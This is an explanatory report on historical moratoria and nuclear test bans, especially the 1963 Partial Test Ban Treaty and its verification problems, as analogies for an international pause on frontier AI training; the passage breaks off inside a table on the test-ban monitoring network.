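# International moratoria and test bans as models for pausing frontier AI

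## What a moratorium is, and how the cases were chosen

A moratorium is a temporary or provisional stop to a specified activity. States have adopted moratoria on whaling and nuclear tests, scientists have adopted them on risky genetic experiments, and since 2023 campaigners and researchers have called for one on the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Historical comparisons already influence that debate. RAND, an American policy research institute, observes that people use their views of what AI is like to justify particular ways of governing it. It is therefore useful to ask what earlier agreements to stop an activity can teach about an international pause in AI, and where the comparison fails.

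Four international restraints come closest to a pause on frontier AI. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and a looser halt to all nuclear testing followed in the 1990s. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) has kept commercial catch limits at zero since 1986. The states that jointly govern Antarctica agreed in 1991 to prohibit mining there. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration against human cloning.

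### The parts of a moratorium

The word "moratorium" comes from Roman law, where it meant an emperor's edict that let debtors pay late. Scholars have written little about moratoria. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (2016), the legal scholars Herzog and Parson compared twelve of them to work out what a moratorium on climate engineering (deliberate large-scale modification of the climate) might achieve. They found that no earlier study had drawn on more than two.

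For Herzog and Parson, the essential feature of a moratorium is that it is provisional. It may end in permanent prohibition, in resumption, or in resumption under new rules, whereas a ban has no planned end. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a moratorium that nobody has the votes to lift works much like a ban, and some campaigners ask for a moratorium only because they lack the support for a ban.

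Anyone who designs a moratorium has to settle its scope (which activities stop and which may continue) and its actors (who adopts it and whom it binds). The adopters and those bound can be the same people, as when scientists restrain themselves, or different ones, as when a government withholds money from laboratories. A group that binds itself usually has little besides peer pressure to enforce the agreement. The last basic element is the termination condition, which is the date, event or vote that ends or loosens the restraint.

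A moratorium's scope causes the most trouble when the technology is changing. Lawmakers in several countries and American states wrote their cloning laws around the techniques of the day, and scientists then developed methods that some of those laws didn't cover. Herzog and Parson see a general dilemma, in which too broad a scope stops valuable research, while too specific a scope works for a few years before the commitment becomes merely symbolic.

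Termination conditions are often vague. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms control and environmental agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The agreements mostly set out how a single dissatisfied state may leave.

### Why parties agree to stop

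Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by purpose. One type, the risk-management moratorium, gives people time to study a danger and bring it under control. For example, in July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists splice together from different sources. Some researchers thought the committee exaggerated the hazard, but all of them complied. A conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 let most of the work resume under safety rules, and within a few years the rules were clearly stricter than the risk required.

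A principled-conflict moratorium is a partial victory for people who think the activity is wrong in itself and whose minds no safety study could change. The only pure example among the twelve cases concerns American research on fetuses and embryos. Regulations from 1975 required an ethics board to review proposals for federal funding of this research. The board's charter and budget ran out in 1980, nobody renewed them, and the research lost its federal support without Congress having to vote to end it.

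In a bargaining moratorium, parties who know their own interests fairly well suspend actions that could wreck a negotiation. The United States and Mexico agreed to one in 2000 over oil under the Gulf of Mexico. Mexico feared that American firms would drain shared reservoirs from the US side, so the two states banned drilling within 1.4 nautical miles of their new boundary for ten years. They later extended the ban, then lifted it once a 2012 treaty on joint development was in place.

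Nuclear testing fits cleanly into the bargaining type. Whaling and cloning mix worries about risk with the conviction that the act is wrong, and Antarctic mining mixes such a conviction with bargaining over minerals. The whaling moratorium stayed in place after the IWC's own Scientific Committee reported in 1990 that some stocks could sustain hunting, because many supporters objected to whaling regardless of whale numbers. The case labels can mislead, since Herzog and Parson's testing case is about the voluntary pauses that began in 1958, not the 1963 treaty, and their cloning case is mostly about American funding rules and voluntary pledges.

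An AI pause would probably be a mixture too. People who fear the technology would see it as risk management, and rival governments that each want the other to stop would see it as a bargain. Finke notes that some authors would never permit certain levels of AI capability, which amounts to a ban.

### What an AI pause would stop

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model by automatically adjusting hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. Once training is over, people can use the model many times without repeating the run.

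Compute is the processing power used in this work. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the total FLOP of a training run as a key factor in what the model can do.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. Capability is hard to measure, so analysts often use training compute as a proxy. The research group Epoch AI has counted a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it was released. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though newer models have probably exceeded that.

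The frontier changes every year, which makes it hard to ban in a treaty, so most proposals set a compute threshold instead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaving smaller runs alone. People could keep using existing models. The upper limit is about one five-hundredth of the Grok 4 figure, so the plan goes further than a pause and would require new training runs to be much smaller.

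A cap on compute also leaves a gap like the one that opened in the cloning laws. Finke points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under the limit. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on their plan, proposes restricting research on distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites. A full pause would thus cover both large training runs and certain kinds of research, and only the training runs need thousands of specialised chips.

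### Stopping an activity and giving up a weapon

None of the four restraints required anyone to give up weapons or territory. States that stopped testing kept their warheads. The states that claim parts of Antarctica kept their claims when they signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and agreed only that nothing they did under the treaty would strengthen those claims.

This makes agreement easier to reach. A state that gives up a weapon loses security at once and has to trust that its rivals have not hidden a few of theirs, whereas a state that stops an activity loses future gains. It roughly keeps its place relative to others, which suits states that are ahead and frustrates those that are behind. Verification is also different, because other parties have to detect an event rather than count objects in an unknown number of bunkers.

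The drawback of a moratorium is that it preserves the ability to resume. In 2002 the United States adopted a programme to shorten the time it would need to restart nuclear testing, while still observing its moratorium. Breakout, a secret or sudden return to the forbidden activity to gain a lead, remains possible for as long as the restraint lasts. An AI pause would leave the chips, data centres, engineers and existing models in place. They would also become more useful if algorithms kept improving, so a breakout in the tenth year could achieve more than one in the first.

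### Detectability and durability

The value of such a restraint depends largely on two properties. Detectability is how likely other parties are to notice a violation in time to respond. Durability is how long the restraint keeps working as the incentives to break it change.

A restraint can last even when violations are hard to detect, as a case outside the four shows. In 1983 the parties to the London Convention, which governs dumping at sea, adopted a voluntary moratorium on dumping radioactive waste. The Soviet Union officially claimed that it had dumped none, but a 1993 report disclosed that it had done so routinely. Despite these violations, the moratorium lasted until 1993, when the parties turned it into a ban after public pressure had grown and the British seafarers' union had refused to handle the waste. Detecting violations also does not guarantee that a restraint will last. The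 nuclear testing pause of 1958 ended when the nuclear powers resumed testing in 1961, even though everyone knew about the new tests.

The words "in time" matter in the definition of detectability because violations do harm at different speeds. Barrels dumped on the seabed do their harm slowly, so finding them ten years late can still prevent some of it. That would be too late for a training run that gave one state a decisive lead.

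### Four legal forms

| Restraint | Legal form | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water (1963) | Treaty of unlimited duration | A party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests |
| Commercial whaling (in effect from 1986) | Catch limit of zero under a 1946 convention | The IWC can raise the limit by a three-quarters vote |
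| Antarctic mining (1991) | Treaty prohibition with a review clause | No expiry date; after fifty years the parties may hold a review conference |
| Human cloning (2005) | Non-binding declaration of the UN General Assembly | No obligation to end |

Strictly speaking, only the whaling decision is a moratorium. The test ban treaty and the Antarctic prohibition are bans. Herzog and Parson call the Antarctic prohibition a fifty-year moratorium, but fifty years is only when a review becomes available, and the prohibition continues if nobody asks for one. The halt to nuclear testing since the 1990s fits none of the four rows because it rests on national moratoria alongside a 1996 treaty that has never entered into force.

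A moratorium's legal strength does not reliably predict how well it works. Herzog and Parson judged that the unilateral test moratoria had mostly succeeded in preventing tests, although they were not legally binding. The whaling decision binds members of the IWC, but a state can exempt itself by objecting within ninety days, and Norway hunts whales commercially under such an objection.

### Few cases, and not a random sample

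Four or five cases are very few, and they are familiar partly because the restraint lasted long enough for people to write about it. Herzog and Parson included only moratoria that had been adopted, had stirred significant debate and had an adequate literature, which excluded proposals such as a universal moratorium on the death penalty. This is a reasonable way to learn how moratoria work once they exist, but it can't show how often people who want a moratorium get one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares AI with nuclear weapons, reports that Zaidi and Dafoe raised a sharper version of this concern in 2021. They warned of an "n=1 problem", in which there is only one history to generalise from, and of possible biases in the record of it.

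It is also unclear how far the agreements caused the halts, since some kind of halt might have come about in each case without one. Most commercial whale stocks had collapsed, and demand was falling, before the IWC acted. The end of the Cold War reduced the need for new warheads, and laboratory methods of maintaining old ones made test explosions less necessary. Antarctica's minerals remain largely unexplored, so nobody knows how strong the temptation to mine them is. Human cloning was still some way from being possible when governments moved against it.

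AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, has examined technologies that stalled this way, through national rules and social norms. *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa 2023) draws together three case studies by Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger. Climate engineering might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for $1 billion to $10 billion, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has effectively prevented even research on it. Many countries have blocked or hampered nuclear power, sometimes losing tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. Italy banned it outright, and American safety oversight multiplied construction costs by ten. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more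 than a month. Ethics boards have a strong incentive to refuse such trials, because they are blamed when an approved trial goes badly and get little credit when one goes well.

Korzekwa is rightly cautious about this evidence, though it looks encouraging for anyone who wants to pause AI. Korzekwa's biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance is that the large sums are gains to society as a whole, and it is unclear which company or government could have captured them. The temptation that somebody actually resisted may therefore have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion. The climate case is even less clear because the damage from warming is not yet very high, so it would be no surprise if nobody had deployed the technology by now anyway. Korzekwa expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or climate engineering.

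AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* also has the selection problem, because its method is to search for cases that might represent resisted temptations and then study the promising ones closely. This can show what resistance looks like, but not how common it is. A companion list, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, names eleven further candidates that the group had not investigated by October 2023. Airships, for example, may have been outcompeted by aeroplanes rather than resisted.

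Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember failures of arms control but pay little attention to technologies that were never built, which would bias them the other way, towards underestimating restraint. For instance, states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Maas concedes that the motives are hard to separate, since cost, infighting, doubts about feasibility and treaty commitments all played some part across the cases.

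Both biases may well be real. There are too few cases to correct for either, but we can ask of each case whether some party wanted to break the restraint and could have done so. Japan and Norway plainly wanted to keep whaling, so the whaling moratorium is evidence of how an agreement holds up under strain. Decades without a mine in Antarctica are weaker evidence, because an AI pause would face strong temptation to break it from its first day.

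## The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had strong reasons to keep testing nuclear weapons, and they tested mostly in the open air. The National Security Archive (2003), an American research group that publishes declassified documents, counts 231 atmospheric explosions by the three countries between 1953 and 1958. Each explosion released fission products, the radioactive fragments of split uranium or plutonium atoms, and some drifted thousands of kilometres before coming down as fallout.

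Fallout became a public issue after Bravo, a US test in the Pacific at the end of February 1954. The designers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Dangerous fallout covered some 5,000 square miles and reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Radiation exposure contributed to the death of one crew member. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that atmospheric testing harmed anyone's health, although its internal studies were raising questions about radioactive strontium in food. In 2001, a US government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

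The UN's scientific committee on radiation found in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* that atmospheric testing gave the world's population a larger total dose than any other man-made source. A few very large bombs account for much of that dose. The 25 biggest tests produced nearly two-thirds of the explosive yield of the 543 atmospheric tests the committee listed.

Public alarm mattered to governments mainly because it lost them allies and prestige. President Eisenhower complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". His Atomic Energy Commission chairman and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and the argument remained unresolved for four years.

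### The pause of 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was halting its tests, while the United States was conducting a large series. Eisenhower's science advisers told him, according to a history from the US National Academies, that a halt could be monitored and that a ban would suit the United States, given how the two weapons programmes compared. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in July and August to work out how to detect tests. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks on a permanent ban were to open on 31 October.

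All three governments hurried to test before the deadline. Vitaly Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* lists 116 explosions in 1958, up from 55 the year before, and none in 1959.

The pause never had many terms. When Eisenhower's one-year offer ran out, he announced that the United States would be free to test again from the end of 1959, but would voluntarily hold off while it negotiated. From then on, three governments were each choosing not to test. They had not agreed on a notice period or inspections, and had no plan for what to do if a fourth country tested, as France did in 1960.

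The negotiators came close to a treaty in the spring of 1960. They had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, with a moratorium on those, and had left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium for a summit in Paris. Then on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended hopes of an agreement in Paris.

In the summer of 1961 the two sides were in a crisis over Berlin, and the Soviet military was pressing Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, to resume testing. Moscow announced new tests on 31 August and held the first the next day. By the end of the year it had carried out 58 atmospheric tests, including one of a 50-megaton bomb. President Kennedy, Eisenhower's successor, responded with an underground test on 15 September. He had wanted it to be bigger than the first Soviet test, which was at least 100 kilotons, but it yielded only 2.6 kilotons.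 The United States did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. The superpowers set off 244 explosions in 1961 and 1962.

The pause failed partly because neither side could rule out secret cheating by the other. In April 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser asked whether the Soviets were testing covertly, and the head of the CIA answered that spotting a small test would be a "matter of luck". That summer a panel of scientists saw no urgent need to resume testing but could not say whether the Soviets were cheating. American defence officials argued that the country had to go ahead with testing because it did not know what others would do. Such suspicions built up for nearly three years, and the pause included no procedure for resolving them.

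The pause also had no notice period, so the Soviet Union could prepare a huge series of tests in private while its diplomats were in Geneva, then give the world one day's warning. A written treaty would probably not have kept Khrushchev from testing during the Berlin crisis, but it might have made him declare his intention some months earlier. Herzog and Parson think the pause still helped to produce the 1963 treaty, because it signalled cooperation and showed that stopping tests was feasible.

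### How to detect a nuclear test

A nuclear explosion in the open air produces sound, a radio pulse, light and radioactive debris, and each requires a different instrument to detect. Herbert Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA article on the 1958 Geneva conference, describes what the experts thought each detection method could do.

A nuclear blast sends a pressure wave through the air. The wave reaches distant stations at different times, which lets analysts work out where it started. The experts agreed that enough stations would detect a one-kiloton explosion (a thousand tons of TNT) up to an altitude of at least 30 kilometres. Sound travels even better in the ocean, where instruments could detect small explosions 10,000 kilometres away. However, meteors and volcanoes can produce similar signals, so a pressure wave alone is weak evidence of a nuclear test.

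Radioactive debris is the real proof of a nuclear explosion. Filters on the ground or on aircraft trap the dust, and laboratories test it for fission products. Ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart would collect samples only after 5 to 20 days and would give a poor idea of where the explosion had been. An aircraft could fly through the drifting cloud after two to five days and do much better. The Soviet delegation resisted aircraft for weeks, plainly because it feared spying, then accepted them on condition that each country fly its own planes with foreign observers on board. Debris sampling also improves the longer a halt lasts, since there is less old fallout to confuse the analysis.

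The radio pulse comes from gamma rays, which knock electrons out of the surrounding air. It helps fix the time of the explosion, but beyond about 1,000 kilometres it is hard to tell from lightning.

Explosions above 30 to 50 kilometres were a separate problem because they make little sound and leave no debris within reach of an aircraft. The Soviets pressed for satellites carrying gamma-ray and neutron detectors. Western delegates wanted equal weight given to radio observation of the upper atmosphere, and the conference recommended neither method because nobody had enough data. The United States launched its first pair of Vela satellites in October 1963, days after the treaty came into force. Later Velas also carried light sensors pointed at the Earth, which could detect the double flash of a nuclear explosion in the air. Very few natural events look like this double flash. The first flash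 lasts about a thousandth of a second, then the glowing shock wave hides the fireball, and a longer flash follows as the shock wave thins.

American acoustic sensors identified the Soviet test of 1 September 1961 almost immediately, before data from any other instrument had arrived. This did not require anyone to enter the Soviet Union, and arms control treaties of the 1970s called such methods "national technical means."

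Almost all of these signals disappear when a bomb is detonated a few hundred metres underground. The debris stays in the rock, and there is no flash or pressure wave to record. The explosion still causes a tremor, but it could be mistaken for one of the thousands of natural tremors in the Soviet Union.

Seismologists in 1958 had one good way to tell earthquakes from explosions. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so the first movement at every station is a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations feel a push first and others a pull. A clear pull at even one station shows that the event was an earthquake. If every station records a push, the event could still be an earthquake, because the stations may have missed the areas where the first movement was a pull. With small events, the first movement also gets lost in background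 noise. The experts wanted at least five stations around each event to record a strong signal, which would let them identify 90 percent of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons.

The size of the monitoring network depended on the smallest underground test it had to detect. The Western delegation first calculated that detecting one-kiloton tests worldwide would take about 650 stations, while the Soviets proposed 100. They settled on a five-kiloton threshold and 160 to 170 land stations, each with about 30 specialists. Of these stations, 15 to 20 would be inside the Soviet Union. Even this network would leave between 20 and 100 unexplained events a year of five kilotons or more, which would have to be inspected on site.

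### The argument over inspections

An inspection team would search the area for fresh shafts, tunnels or signs of heavy transport, and might then have to drill hundreds of feet down for a radioactive sample. The Soviet delegation in Geneva accepted the principle of inspection, and negotiators spent the next five years disagreeing about how many inspections to allow.

American confidence in the Geneva figures collapsed within months. US Air Force analysts concluded from underground tests in late 1958 that earthquakes were much harder to tell from explosions than the experts had thought, and that small earthquakes were much more common. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that catching small tests would mean inspecting every Soviet tremor above half a kiloton, about 1,715 a year. The estimate of how many earthquakes the Soviet Union had was far too high. Soviet scientists had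 challenged it from the start, but the work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the mistake.

Underground tests might also be muffled. Albert Latter, a scientist at RAND, calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would send a much weaker signal into the rock. In theory, a 100-kiloton test could look like a half-kiloton one. Few people thought this practical, since a 10-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres, but nobody could find a flaw in the theory.

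| Period | American and British position on yearly inspections | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | None by November |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10, then 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | None needed for a partial ban | None |

American officials arrived at the figure of 20 inspections a year by proposing to inspect a fifth of the unexplained events above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, or roughly 20 kilotons. They expected about 100 of these a year. If inspectors chose events at random, a state that hid ten tests among the hundred would have about an 11 percent chance (0.8 to the tenth power) that none of them would be inspected. With seven inspections the chance would be about 48 percent, and with three about 74 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real inspectors would have had intelligence to guide them and might have missed the evidence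 when they inspected a test site.

By early 1963 the two sides seemed close to agreeing on the number of annual on-site inspections. The United States' offer of seven appears in a telegram to its Geneva delegation, published by the Office of the Historian as *Todis 806 to Geneva, February 18*, and Kennedy had privately authorised his chief negotiator to settle for five. Khrushchev would not go above three. He believed, or claimed to believe, that an American diplomat had already offered two to four, which the diplomat denied. In March he told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one".

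The dispute was about more than the number of inspections. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev considered more than three tantamount to spying, and he was partly right. At a private White House meeting in January 1959, Eisenhower had valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. Khrushchev also wanted to hide Soviet weakness, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Conservative American senators wanted a system that nobody could cheat, and the US military chiefs thought that a treaty covering underground tests of every size would invite cheating. A compromise at four or five inspections might therefore have failed over the details of the visits, or in the Senate.

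### A treaty without inspectors

The idea of a partial ban was several years old by 1963. In January 1959 John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission since 1958, proposed banning atmospheric tests while allowing underground ones until someone solved the verification problem. The US Secretary of State rejected the idea because it would let Moscow blame the Americans for wrecking the talks. Eisenhower offered a similar ban that April. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered an atmospheric ban in September 1961, then a choice between a full and a partial ban in August 1962. The Soviet government rejected all of these offers.

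Khrushchev dropped his opposition to a partial test ban in a speech in East Berlin on 2 July 1963. The Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had frightened both sides, and in June Kennedy had made a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev admired. The Soviet Union was also quarrelling with China, which was building its own bomb and would be isolated by a test ban. When talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, the Western negotiators first raised a comprehensive ban, and Khrushchev promptly withdrew every concession he had made on inspection. The two sides agreed the text of a partial ban within days.

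Leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the hardest verification problem. Each side could already detect tests in the air and under water from its own territory, ships and aircraft, so neither needed the 170 stations or the inspectors proposed earlier. None of the treaty's five articles deals with verification, and the treaty created no organisation.

Article I, as printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1964), obliges each party not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. The second phrase matters because American officials had hoped to dig canals with nuclear devices, and a state could disguise a weapon test as an engineering project. The article also bans explosions in any other environment, which in practice means underground, if they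 leave radioactive debris outside the territory of the state responsible. Parties also may not help anyone else carry out a prohibited test.

The treaty is "of unlimited duration", but a party may leave on three months' notice if, in its own judgement, "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States needed this clause to win Senate approval and had wanted it to mention nuclear explosions explicitly, with China in mind. Soviet negotiators refused, possibly because they did not want to seem under American pressure to deal with the Chinese bomb, and the two sides compromised on the phrase about subject matter. Amendments need a majority of all parties, including all three original ones, so any of those three can block a change.

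The US Joint Chiefs of Staff backed the treaty on conditions that included continued testing and better monitoring. The government also kept ships, aircraft and Pacific test sites ready for a return to atmospheric testing, in a programme that ran until 1993 and cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it came into force on 10 October 1963. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 125 parties today.

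### Testing after 1963

| Tests | To the end of 1963 | From 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union and Britain, atmosphere or under water | 457 | 0 |
| United States, Soviet Union and Britain, underground | 136 | 1,199 |
| France and China, atmosphere | 4 | 69 |
| France and China, underground | 5 | 177 |

These totals are sums of the yearly figures in Fedchenko's table. The first row is among the clearest results arms control has produced, and the second shows that testing moved underground. Between 1945 and 1963 the three original parties averaged about 31 tests a year of all kinds. From 1964 until the last American test in 1992 they averaged about 41, nearly all of them American or Soviet. The treaty didn't reduce testing, though the parties never again held as many tests in a year as the 177 they held in 1962.

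Radioactivity took longer to fall, because debris from the giant tests of 1961 and 1962 came down from the stratosphere over several years. The UN committee estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at a little over 0.1 millisieverts and had dropped to about 0.005 by 2000. Natural sources give people about 2.4 millisieverts a year, so the average dose from fallout was never large, although people living near the test sites received far more.

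Underground tests by both superpowers sometimes vented radioactive gas and particles that crossed borders, which Article I forbids. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes how American officials identified Soviet "technical violations" but kept quiet about them under a gentlemen's agreement, since American tests leaked too. The same officials worried that secret Pentagon flights to monitor French atmospheric tests might count as participation in them. The parties ignored breaches they had detected, probably because the leaks were accidents and each side preferred a treaty with small breaches to a public row.

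France and China never signed. Kennedy had hinted to President de Gaulle that American help might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, but de Gaulle declined because the help would come with conditions. France carried out 46 atmospheric tests between 1966 and 1974. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, fourteen months after the signing in Moscow, and conducted 23 atmospheric tests, the last in 1980.

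France's tests took place in the South Pacific, and in May 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice. France had not joined the treaty, so they argued from general international law, including their right to keep fallout off their territory. In June the Court ordered France to avoid tests that would deposit fallout on either country while the case went on. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings and set off six more atmospheric explosions that year and nine in 1974. During 1974, however, the French president and ministers said publicly that France would move its tests underground. That December the Court held, by nine votes to six, that these statements legally bound France and that nothing remained to decide.

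The judges therefore never ruled on whether atmospheric testing was lawful. It is hard to know how much the cases mattered, since France was already learning to test underground and faced protests across the Pacific. But the cases did turn a political promise into a legal obligation, which France kept.

### The flash of 1979

On 22 September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. It looked like a small nuclear explosion. A White House panel of scientists concluded in 1980 that it probably wasn't one, and suggested that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and thrown off fragments that reflected sunlight. Other American government scientists and intelligence analysts disagreed, and aircraft sampling the air found no debris that could settle the matter.

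The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* leaves the event out because no government has officially determined that it was a test. It adds that independent experts have strong evidence for an atmospheric test, probably by Israel in cooperation with South Africa. Israel had signed the treaty in 1963, and South Africa joined on the day it came into force. If those experts are right, a monitoring satellite detected two parties breaking the treaty, and neither was penalized.

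This episode is the hardest to reconcile with the view that detection is enough. The satellite worked, but one kind of evidence from one instrument left room for a credible innocent explanation. An official finding that a test had taken place would also have forced Washington to confront a friendly government, which may have made the innocent explanation more welcome.

### Why it lasted, and what it left alone

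A common and largely convincing explanation for the treaty's success is that it banned only tests its parties could detect. Negotiators failed for five years to agree on underground tests, which their instruments could not reliably detect, then reached a deal within days once they dropped them. None of the three original parties is known to have tested in the air, in space or under water since. A government planning such a test had to assume that its rivals would know within days or weeks.

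The treaty prohibited only what its parties could do without. McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, advised in 1962 that a ban limited to the atmosphere would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. Underground tests cost more but met most of the laboratories' needs. France and China were still building their first arsenals, so they had much more to lose and stayed out. Other countries could easily see what they were doing.

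The tests banned by the treaty were both easy to detect and easy for the superpowers to replace with underground tests, so the history does not show which of these made the treaty work. An AI pause would not have both advantages, since the largest training runs are probably the easiest to notice but also the ones developers least want to give up.

Critics hold that the treaty ended a health hazard but did not stop the arms race. The National Security Archive argues that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground testing routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpower race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making testing much more expensive. The critics are right about the arms race, given the 1,199 later tests. The treaty probably also weakened the campaign for a full ban, because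 fallout had been the reason most people cared about testing. States did not conclude a comprehensive treaty until 1996.

The partial treaty was not necessarily a mistake. The alternative in July 1963 was very likely no treaty at all, since Khrushchev had just withdrawn his offer of inspections and the Joint Chiefs would have fought a full ban in the Senate. Without a treaty, more atmospheric tests would have followed and produced more fallout.

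It is harder to judge whether the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Far fewer did, but the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and American security guarantees to allies also contributed to that. Even in 1963, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency doubted that a test ban alone would be much of an obstacle. The treaty did not stop China. India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006 all held their first tests underground, which the treaty allowed, though North Korea had never joined it.

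## The halt to nuclear testing since the 1990s

The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, and the nuclear powers continued them for almost thirty years. The two largest then stopped within two years of each other, although no treaty required it. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990. A protest movement in Kazakhstan helped close the main Soviet test site there in August 1991, and on 5 October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a one-year halt to testing. Russia inherited the weapons and kept extending the pause. France suspended its Pacific tests in April 1992.

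That autumn the US Congress forced a halt on a reluctant President Bush by attaching it to a spending bill. The law stopped American tests for nine months and allowed no more than 15 after that. From October 1996 it banned them unless another country tested after that date. The last American test was on 23 September 1992, and Bush's successor, Bill Clinton, carried out none of the 15 permitted tests. Britain had to stop too, because it tested in Nevada. China continued testing until 29 July 1996 and began its own moratorium the next day.

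In November 1993 the UN General Assembly unanimously asked the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus, to draft a full ban. The talks ended on 9 August 1996 without consensus, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a history published by an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons. India had refused to agree, objecting that the draft had no timetable for disarmament and that the established nuclear powers could keep improving their weapons with computers and laboratory experiments. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, where a majority was enough, and it adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) on 10 September.

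### The 44-state rule

Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty repeats the 1963 ban on nuclear explosions almost word for word but applies it everywhere, including underground (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026).

The ban has never come into force. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, it takes effect 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it. All 44 were members of the Geneva conference with nuclear power or research reactors. The rule was meant to bring in the five recognised nuclear powers as well as India, Israel and Pakistan, which stood outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in effect it gave each of the 44 a veto. The CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation preparing for the treaty, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but nine of the 44 have not ratified.

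| Missing states | Position |
|---|---|
| China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States | Signed but never ratified |
| India, North Korea, Pakistan | Never signed |
| Russia | Signed, ratified in 2000, revoked its ratification in November 2023 |

The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and no president has asked it to vote again. Russian officials justified revoking Russia's ratification in 2023 as a way to match the United States, and said Russia would keep its moratorium as long as the Americans kept theirs.

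Signing a treaty creates a legal duty not to defeat its object and purpose. In *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, a brief for the Deep Cuts Commission arms control project, Rusten (2026) says this duty binds China, Russia and the United States. The duty is weak because, under the general law of treaties, it lasts only until a signatory makes clear that it does not intend to join, and no notice period applies.

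### The monitoring network

The signatories began building a system to verify compliance without waiting for the treaty to take effect. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* describes a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By February 2026, 307 of these 337 facilities were certified and running.

| Technology | Planned size | What it records |
|---|---|---|
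| Seismic | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations | Shock waves in the ground |
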